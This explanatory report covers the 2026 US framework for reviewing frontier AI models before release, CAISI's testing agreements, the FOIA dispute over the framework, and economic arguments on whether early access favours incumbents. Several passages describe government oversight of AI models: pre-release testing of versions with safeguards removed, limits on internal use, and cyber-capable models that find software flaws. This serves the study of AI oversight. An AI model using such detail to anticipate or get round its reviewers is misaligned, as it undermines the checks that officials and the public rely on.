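# Early access for regulated AI firms and its effects on competition and rules

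## What early access is and how the American system works

In a regulated industry, early access is information or permission that some firms receive before their rivals. It became a public dispute in the United States in August 2026. On August 4, White House staff met a group of technology companies to go through a new framework for reviewing frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Under the framework, federal officials would examine these models before release if the developers agreed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which relied on three unnamed sources, reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that companies without an invitation knew nothing of its contents.

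Critics quickly objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving.

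"Access" here covers two privileges, and a firm can hold one without the other. An information privilege means seeing draft rules, thresholds, test methods or a regulator's thinking before others do. The companies at the August briefing had this. A testing privilege is permission to test, operate or certify a product, or to have a regulator review it, before others may. A developer has this privilege when government reviewers will accept its model but not a competitor's, and a bank has it when it may run an unreleased model on its own software to look for vulnerabilities. Nvidia, the chipmaker, is also a top American developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its staff took part in the August meetings and heard the terms, but the framework reportedly leaves open-weight models out, so Nvidia got the information without a review for those models.

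Developers are the obvious holders of either privilege, but customers and outside testers can hold them too. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model first to select partners so that they could harden their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outside testers are evaluation firms that examine a model at a developer's invitation, so they work with products their competitors have not seen. The big AI companies can limit the testers' access or dispense with their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Which rivals are affected depends on which group holds the privilege. If a hospital chain gains anything from early use of a model, it gains an advantage over other hospitals, not over OpenAI.

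Three terms from economics help explain the worry about favouritism. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to get in or catch up with the leaders. An entry barrier is a cost or delay that burdens entrants more than incumbents. Suppose every firm must pay two million dollars for a safety review. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice the expense, but a start-up may have to raise the money first. Secrecy about the threshold for review can have a similar effect, because firms that know the threshold can plan a launch around it while others have to guess.

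Regulatory capture is a different charge, that regulation has been steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials who hear mostly from three companies may come to see the problem as those companies do. Industry comments on a draft rule are not enough to establish capture. A critic would have to show that officials changed the rule in response and that the change harmed the public.

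Other regulated industries have similar arrangements. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States can talk with the nuclear regulator before it applies for approval, a practice called pre-application engagement. In aviation, the regulator lets aircraft makers' own staff make some findings of compliance on its behalf, which is called delegated certification.

### Executive Order 14409

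The August framework grew out of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Trump had postponed signing an earlier draft because he disliked parts of it and feared it would get in the way of the American lead over China, and the White House never released that draft, CBS News reported. Officials had at one point considered a 90-day review of new models, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and the signed order cut this to 30 days.

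Section 3 of the order gave three cabinet members sixty days to build the system. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency). The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consulting role. The system is designed as a security programme, which partly explains its secrecy.

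These officials first had to create a benchmark, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "frontier model" because only cyber capabilities count. As the order is worded, a model that is exceptional at biology but only modestly skilled at hacking would not be covered.

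The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Officials then share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they choose who receives them. The order therefore gives some developers an information advantage, since one could know roughly where the threshold for qualifying lies while another with a similarly strong model does not.

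The next steps are optional for the developer. It may ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If so, it may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That release is an intermediate stage, when chosen organisations can use the model but the public cannot. Press accounts often describe the period, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release. During the review, government staff must respect conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

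Developer and government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order directs the Homeland Security Secretary to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The reasoning is that a model that can find long-overlooked flaws in software is useful to whoever runs it first, so the people who maintain the software should have it before attackers do. A separate clearinghouse, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) identifies in a court filing as "GOLD EAGLE", is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But joint selection gives officials a say in who may be a private company's first customers, which is an unusual power for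 a voluntary scheme.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so developers are formally free to release models without taking part. The analysis on Mondaq concludes that participation may still prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described a system that depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "de facto licensing regime". These are predictions and opinions, but the administration's earlier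 actions give them some support. In June, before the framework existed, it had put two Anthropic models under export controls, as Forlini noted, and had asked OpenAI to limit its next launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Under a clause that is standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that is not invited to a briefing therefore cannot use the order to demand an invitation.

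### The testing agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Commerce Department, was testing unreleased models well before June 2026. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. This brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

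Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate a model before its public release, continue assessing it afterward, and do other research with the developer. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because ordinary safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests and would keep testers from seeing what it could do for an attacker. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models or break down the total by developer, so outsiders can't tell whether the work was spread evenly across the five developers or concentrated on the two with older agreements.

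These agreements give developers both privileges. People with security clearances examine the developer's model, and the developer gets information back, which NIST says drives voluntary product improvements. Developers without an agreement have to find out some other way how their models would fare.

The centre has since lost some of its standing. The Associated Press reported that it had changed its name (to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The end of publication matters most here, because developers with no agreement could previously at least read about how other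 companies' models had done.

### What the August framework contains

The order left the practical terms to the framework, and almost all public information about them comes from unnamed people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "Closed-source" means the developer keeps the model's parameters private. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

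If that account is right, the definition has changed. Under the June order, a model is covered when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, whether or not its parameters are open. The reported August wording adds a condition about closed models and replaces the measurement with two general phrases. The classified threshold may still determine which models are covered, with the phrases only introducing it. But according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, the government's definition amounts to telling developers that they will know a new frontier model when they are making one. A company that talks to officials every week can work with such a rule because it can ask them what it means, but the rule is close to useless for a company with no contacts in the administration.

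The framework does not cover open-weight models for now. Its text reportedly provides that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. But according to Mitchell's sources, officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems also appeared likely to fall outside it.

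Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. A developer can change a model a great deal in its last months, so a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product. But reviewers would then get the model near the launch date, when a serious finding is most expensive to act on. Late testing also does not address the risks of a model that the developer's own staff are already using.

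That last point may explain why another reported term drew attention. During the 30-day review, "employees" would have only limited access to the model, which would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The sentence in Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan read it as a limit on the developer's own staff, and remarked that internal use of unreleased models had been a blind spot in many earlier proposals. On that reading, the term would be a real constraint, because a company could not freely use its own best model for a month. But the term could just as well limit government staff, since the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access. No one has published the text, so Nolan's reading remains a guess.

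The review would involve officials from various parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge. Sources told Axios in September that the framework includes no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. Sources still could not say how a developer should engage the government or who would review the models. Some people at the August meeting felt they had received little guidance, while others told Mitchell that this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology.

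### Who was in the room

Accounts differ on how many companies attended the briefing. An unnamed source told Nolan that only a handful did, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also referred to "a handful of tech firms". Two days before Nolan's article, Forlini, citing unnamed sources in the same magazine, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". A White House official had said the day before that the administration was talking with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A month later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies had generally not been part of the conversations. Stan (2026) took a similar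 view of open-source developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

These reports may be compatible. Axios wrote of "meetings", so a source at one meeting could have seen few companies while others attended another. But every attendee named in the reports is a large company or a leading laboratory. It is plausible that small firms took part, but there is little evidence for it so far.

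Accounts also differ on who saw the text in advance. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft before the August deadline, and its September story described industry sending back "red lines", meaning proposed changes marked on the draft. But on the morning of the briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*) that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Perhaps the companies commented on an early draft and then had to wait for the final version. If the Axios account is right, three developers had a chance to influence the wording, a larger privilege than hearing it read out. Officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so even these companies have been working largely from memory.

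### Whether the text is public

By early November 2026 the White House had still not published the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require the framework's publication. Asked about this in August, the White House official quoted by Axios said the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Semafor reported that officials had also told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. News broke on September 9 that more than two dozen organisations had asked for the text in a letter, and CBS News reported the next day that it was still unreleased. The accord that several AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 is a separate set of voluntary promises about internal controls, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's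 AI Strategy* (2026) summarises.

The main attempt to force publication is a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, which requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1, also seeking the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), officials had blacked out nearly all of the content, and the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials in the conversation.

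On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the rest, despite the parties' September agreement, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The office withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, according to the government's letter and index, which Bot Mutiny reviewed in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The withheld records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Among other grounds, the office invoked FOIA's national-security exemption and warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with the August remark in which the official took for granted that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents.

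The index has more information about customers than about the framework. Twenty-eight of the records are government messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners are cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early customers before they had finished the rules for doing so. The office said it withheld the names because they come from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Joint selection therefore appears to start with a developer's existing customers, and a hospital or bank that is not on such a list has no visible way to apply.

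## The case that early access protects established firms

People who think early access protects incumbents mostly accept that governments have reasons to review powerful products. They object to the market effects of only some firms knowing the terms of the review. A firm that learns about a rule early can profit from the head start, even if it never asked for it and the officials acted in good faith. The August briefing on frontier AI models is the current example, but the theory is half a century old and was first applied to trucking, airlines and oil.

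### Why an industry might want rules

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would ask for rules rather than cash because cash attracts newcomers. If the government paid a subsidy to every oil refiner, new refiners would open to collect it and each refiner's share would shrink. A limit on entry keeps the gains with the firms already in the market. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and that regulation would often slow the growth of new firms.

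In one of his examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In another, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Protecting the roads seems an unlikely reason for the difference.

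Other parts of the article fit the theory of incumbent protection less well. Stigler observed that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, so it may not apply to an industry with a few leading laboratories.

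Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although most readers now associate the article with it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article, but the first weakness it lists is that Stigler "overclaims". The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman has since offered, in which rules that do improve health or safety can still hold back competition because large firms cope with them more easily. The argument about early access depends only on this milder version.

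Stigler explained why incumbents might want rules, but said less about how a rule that also costs them money could leave them better off. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how, comparing the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The predator loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, because competitors with higher costs produce less, and the leading firm can then charge more or take their customers. This can work even if the competitors stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

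In their model, a dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small firms produce until one more unit would cost them more than that price. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's. The small firms cut back and the market price rises by $2, so the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on every unit it sells. In general, if its sales don't change, the dominant firm gains whenever the price rises by more than its average cost does.

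How much the price rises depends on the customers. If they need the product, most of the small firms' extra cost ends up in the price. If they would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price stays the same and the leader just has higher costs.

### How a head start becomes an advantage

Firms with early access can learn the review criteria before they design a model. Developers make many important decisions about a model months before release. If a developer knows early what level of hacking skill will trigger a government review, it can plan the launch accordingly. It can also build the model for the review, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* notes, for instance by keeping its hacking skill below that level. A developer that finds out late must change a nearly finished model or wait. Semafor reported a related industry worry that companies left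 out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

A firm with large sales can also spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance. In an invented example, a review costs any developer $20 million in staff time, secure facilities and legal advice. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 20% for a company with $100 million. If the smaller company learns the threshold only after training its model, it spends another $15 million on redesign and loses $5 million in sales from the delay, which brings its total to $40 million, or 40% of revenue. The larger company attended the briefing and designed for the threshold from the start, so it still pays $20 million.

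Learning late accounts for only half of the smaller company's cost. If officials had told everyone the threshold on the same day, the company would still have owed 20% of its revenue because it is small. Critics of early access often fail to separate the effect of late notice from the effect of size. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a start-up can afford, since it may have raised a great deal from investors before selling much. A small developer whose models stay well below the threshold may never need a review.

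Still, the worry about fixed costs has precedents. According to the Conversable Economist, Peltzman cites American regulators' demand for proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms handle far better than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, once published a similar argument that seemingly uniform rules burden smaller American carmakers most and can concentrate the market in the largest.

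These costs are fixed, unlike the ones in the $3 example. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the older theory, including Salop and Scheffman's model, concentrated on costs that vary with output. A single bill for a review doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it gives a surviving rival little reason to raise its prices. It matters when it leads a firm to stay out of the market or quit. Anyone trying to show harm from a fixed cost should therefore look for missing competitors before higher prices.

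Official approval may also give a firm an advantage, even when the approval is voluntary. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the one that government experts have examined. The bank can't read their assessment, but the manager who signs the contract can more easily defend the choice if something goes wrong. If enough customers do the same, developers without a review lose sales even though no law stops them from selling.

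Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, offers a precedent in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. By Gomez's account, it designated three rating firms but never published criteria for others to qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The comparison has a weak point, because the commission created demand for the ratings by using them in its own rules, whereas nothing reported about the AI framework mentions a public certificate or seal. The idea that customers will insist on a reviewed model is still a forecast.

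Finally, firms that deal with a regulator early get to know its staff, and learn what worries them and whom to call when a review stalls. This matters most when the rules are vague. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts a process that has published thresholds and fixed timelines with official discretion, which "rests on relationships". The R Street Institute says in an article on AI safety rules that large incumbents have already done the work of organising themselves politically. Entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market have nobody to speak for them. Lawmakers and regulators also depend on the industry for technical knowledge, and they are likely to ask the firms they already know.

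Some evidence from medicine suggests that good standing with a regulator saves a firm time. Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status* quotes a study of 884 applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, between 1990 and 2004. Drugs from firms in the top 15% of the field's "knowledge hierarchy" spent about two hundred days less in review than drugs from a firm of median status. The study concluded that the quality of the particular drug was not the main reason. In AI, two hundred days could be most of a model's commercial life. But the study measured status, which a firm can acquire without any private briefing.

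### Why later drugs waited longer

The fullest test of whether approval systems favour early firms also concerns the FDA. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs that were submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. It tested whether the first drugs in a market niche, such as treatments for a particular disease, were approved faster than the drugs that followed. It used duration analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen.

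Later drugs waited longer for approval, both over the whole period and in many subsamples. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with an extra 3.6 months of expected approval time. Because the measure is logarithmic, moving from first to second adds as much expected time as moving from second to fourth. The paper's theoretical model predicts the same pattern even when the later drugs are better, in which case patients are worse off as well as the companies.

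This supports the view that approval can protect whichever firm arrives first, but it counts against the usual explanation, which is that companies have captured the regulator. If they had, differences between companies should have accounted for much of the pattern. Carpenter and colleagues found that differences between diseases mattered a great deal and differences between firms did not. They favoured an explanation they called consumer co-optation, in which the pressure on the regulator comes from patients. People with an untreated disease have strong reasons to demand a first drug, but a second is less urgent once they have one. An official who responds to patients will therefore slow down later entrants even without trying to help any company.

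The other FDA study's finding about status doesn't contradict this, because prestigious firms may get quicker reviews without being the reason later drugs wait. Neither study is about secret rules. Carpenter and colleagues looked only at approved drugs, so their result leaves out companies that gave up or failed. It is also unclear whether earlier entrants would have the same advantage in AI. Patients press for the first treatment of a disease, but the first model with a new hacking ability is likely to alarm reviewers more than the fifth.

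### Who makes the argument in 2026

A letter that 28 organisations sent to President Trump on September 9 applies these ideas most directly to the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology head the list of signatories, which ranges from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. The signatories argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. They wrote that a framework shared only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench those companies' models.

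The signatories wrote only that this "may" happen, and they did not name a developer that had lost money or changed a product because of the secrecy. Competition takes up one paragraph of the letter, and most of the rest is about public accountability and the needs of Congress. The signatories also accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They were a broad group, so they were unlikely to be speaking only for one set of companies, but that does not make their prediction about the market any more certain.

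On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on a separate issue, calling for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) gives the essay's title as "We Must Pace the Frontier". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to slow down could look like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei therefore asked the government to consider waivers that would let American AI companies coordinate on safety standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

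Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but the company fit his description. In June Amodei had proposed mandatory testing of advanced models for several kinds of danger, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

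Ferguson's reasoning resembles Stigler's, but he was not criticising the review framework, which his own administration wrote. His remarks are evidence that a senior competition official takes the general danger seriously, but they do not establish who gained from the August briefing.

Gomez was also responding to the waiver. In his September 13 post, he calls the large laboratories' proposals "a cartel by any other name" and asks who should write the rules for AI. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, and *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that two days later he said the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry. He also has a commercial interest. When export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, Cohere's chief AI officer spoke of a "huge number of inbounds" from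 businesses looking for other suppliers, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Gomez may still be right, and a smaller competitor is well placed to notice a barrier, but he would gain from weaker American incumbents whether or not his history of rating agencies is a good guide to AI.

Even the big laboratories did not agree that they needed the waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said three of them could already discuss safety without one, The Indian Express reported. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, citing the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The suit concerns cooperation between incumbents rather than what the government gives them, which is the issue in the dispute over early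 access.

Free-market critics come closer to addressing the review itself. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), a Cato article from July, predicted that government vetting of models would probably lead to regulatory capture. But the article predates the August framework, and its main complaint is that officials have too much unchecked power. Its chief example is the June export controls on Anthropic, which had to negotiate privately to have them lifted. A large firm may be better able to conduct such talks than a small one, but the example is weak evidence that large firms are protected, since Anthropic had its best models taken off the market and no small firm did.

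The R Street article applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which were good for bootleggers' business. In AI, sincere safety advocates supply the moral argument for regulation, and incumbents profit from the costs it imposes on competitors. On this theory, the two groups could produce protectionist rules without conspiring. However, the article discusses AI safety legislation in general and does not examine the review framework. R Street's Adam Thierer has criticised the framework separately, and the institute signed the September letter.

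### What would show that the view is right

Salop and Scheffman tied the exclusion of rivals to three conditions that critics of early access can apply: the dominant firm profits, its competitors suffer and consumers lose. The first is uncertain for frontier AI because the reported framework covers only closed models, so the large closed-model developers would bear most of the reviews. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, as quoted in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The critics need to show that these companies gain more from hearing the terms early than they lose from the reviews.

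Evidence of harm to competitors would be more concrete, such as a developer that had to redesign a model because it learned the threshold late, or one that lost a contract because it could not obtain a review. The R Street article describes a market that was already competitive, in which leadership had alternated among five or six companies, about ten more were close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. If early access is shutting rivals out, the number of close competitors should shrink or prices should fall more slowly. Even then, buyers would be worse off only if the security benefits of the review did not make up for the loss of choice.

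The critics would also have to separate the effects of early access from those of large firms' other advantages. If a start-up cannot afford a $20 million review, for example, publishing the threshold would not solve its problem. Late launches by small developers would not by themselves prove capture either. Latecomers waited months longer in the FDA's records, but Carpenter and colleagues found little sign that the established companies were responsible.

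## The case that early access makes rules safer and better informed

Supporters of early access argue that before officials can write a rule for AI, they must decide how much hacking skill is dangerous and how to measure it, and that they are likely to get both wrong if they have never worked with a powerful model. Only a few companies make such models, so officials have to learn from them. Supporters also argue that the people who maintain important software need time to repair it before attackers have the same tools. They add that the first company through a new process bears costs its competitors later avoid. If so, some of what looks like a favour to established firms is closer to a burden.

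### Learning what to test

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), three years before the executive order. They argued that waiting for harm before writing rules would be risky, because models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned or noticed, and those abilities soon spread to other developers. But regulators who don't understand the technology may regulate the wrong things or cause unintended harm. They therefore wanted regulators to see inside AI development through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. The paper's 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have had to follow the rules.

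Officials need to examine models because test results depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and poor testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks when simply asked to, but 70 when testers give it the right software tools and let it retry. Officials who relied on the simple test might set the threshold at 50 solved tasks and miss the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside testers to have experience with the most advanced models, wide access and enough time, and warned that shallow testing could give false assurance.

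Drug regulation offers some historical support. Congress gave federal officials power over drugs in 1906, but at first they could act only against products already on sale, as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had advanced and crises had forced it to act. The FDA's experience then helped change its tests. In some fields it now approves most new drugs on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. On this account, officials can learn from running a light scheme what a stricter one would need.

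Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that AI is ready for drug-style approval. Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them in large trials. Nobody has comparable indicators for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, so officials may learn less from forty models than from forty drugs. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn if society can't easily recover from the first serious error.

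CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, gives similar reasons for its agreements with developers. Its director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI, and NIST said experts from other agencies regularly give feedback through a task force. But the announcement gives no example of a test that the centre improved because of something it saw in an unreleased model.

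The government also loses this kind of knowledge when staff leave. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and lasted four days in the job. White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Hiring is awkward for the government because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

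### Why the group is small

According to Tom's Hardware, the five companies with testing agreements are the full set of major American frontier developers. An agency that wants to study the most capable models can hardly avoid these companies, and a start-up without such a model has nothing for the agency to test. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval before release may even depend on an industry with few firms, because officials can then tell who is developing what, though they add that nobody has proved this. Either way, the argument is uncomfortable for supporters of early access, because a regulator that finds a small industry easier to watch has less reason to welcome newcomers.

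Few models get a review because there are few frontier developers, but that doesn't explain why only a few companies should know the terms. Officials need a model to test it, but they could tell a thousand other companies how the review works. The argument from scarcity would also weaken if frontier models became cheap to build. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that training would continue to need large resources, and accepted that regulators might have to focus on how people use models if millions could make one. The August framework reportedly already leaves out open-weight models, so officials who rely on it won't learn from every strong model.

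### A head start for defenders

A model that can find a software flaw for defenders can also find it for attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that anyone with a new model needs 20 days to find a certain flaw. The software's maker then needs 30 days to write a repair, and its customers need 60 days to install it, so they are all protected on day 110. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can exploit the flaw for 90 days. Giving defenders the model 30 days early would cut that to 60 days, and giving it to them 90 days early would leave attackers no time to exploit the flaw.

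Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme that gave selected organisations the Mythos Preview model in April 2026, has this stated purpose. Shortly before, the company had accidentally leaked a draft announcement. The draft warned of coming models that would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article's columnist disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic.

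Anthropic also wanted time to build safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less risky model before offering anything as strong as Mythos to everyone. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted this plan on his blog and called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off". His approval carries some weight because he was not one of the trusted partners and had to wait for access. But Anthropic was describing the danger of its own product, and a company can gain publicity by calling its model too powerful to sell.

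How long a head start lasts depends on security as well as on how quickly others catch up, since a single leak can end it. Anderljung and colleagues collected some early examples, which they did not present as typical. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind took about seven months to develop a stronger model than OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers, but users posted its parameters online within a week.

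The government's review may leave defenders less time. It comes before the release to trusted partners, so a software maker could wait a month for a model that attackers may soon be able to match.

### The cost of going first

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% longer in the FDA's approval process than the devices that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. This is evidence against the claim by critics of early access that firms gain from reaching the regulator first. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the method in detail.

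The dissertation covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, from three decades of approvals. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories called product codes. Stern mainly compared the first device approved in each code, the pioneer, with the first device whose maker applied after that approval. She adjusted for the company, the year, the medical speciality, the company's earlier approvals and any priority treatment. Pioneers waited significantly longer for approval, but Stern found no clear delay for devices that came second, third or fourth.

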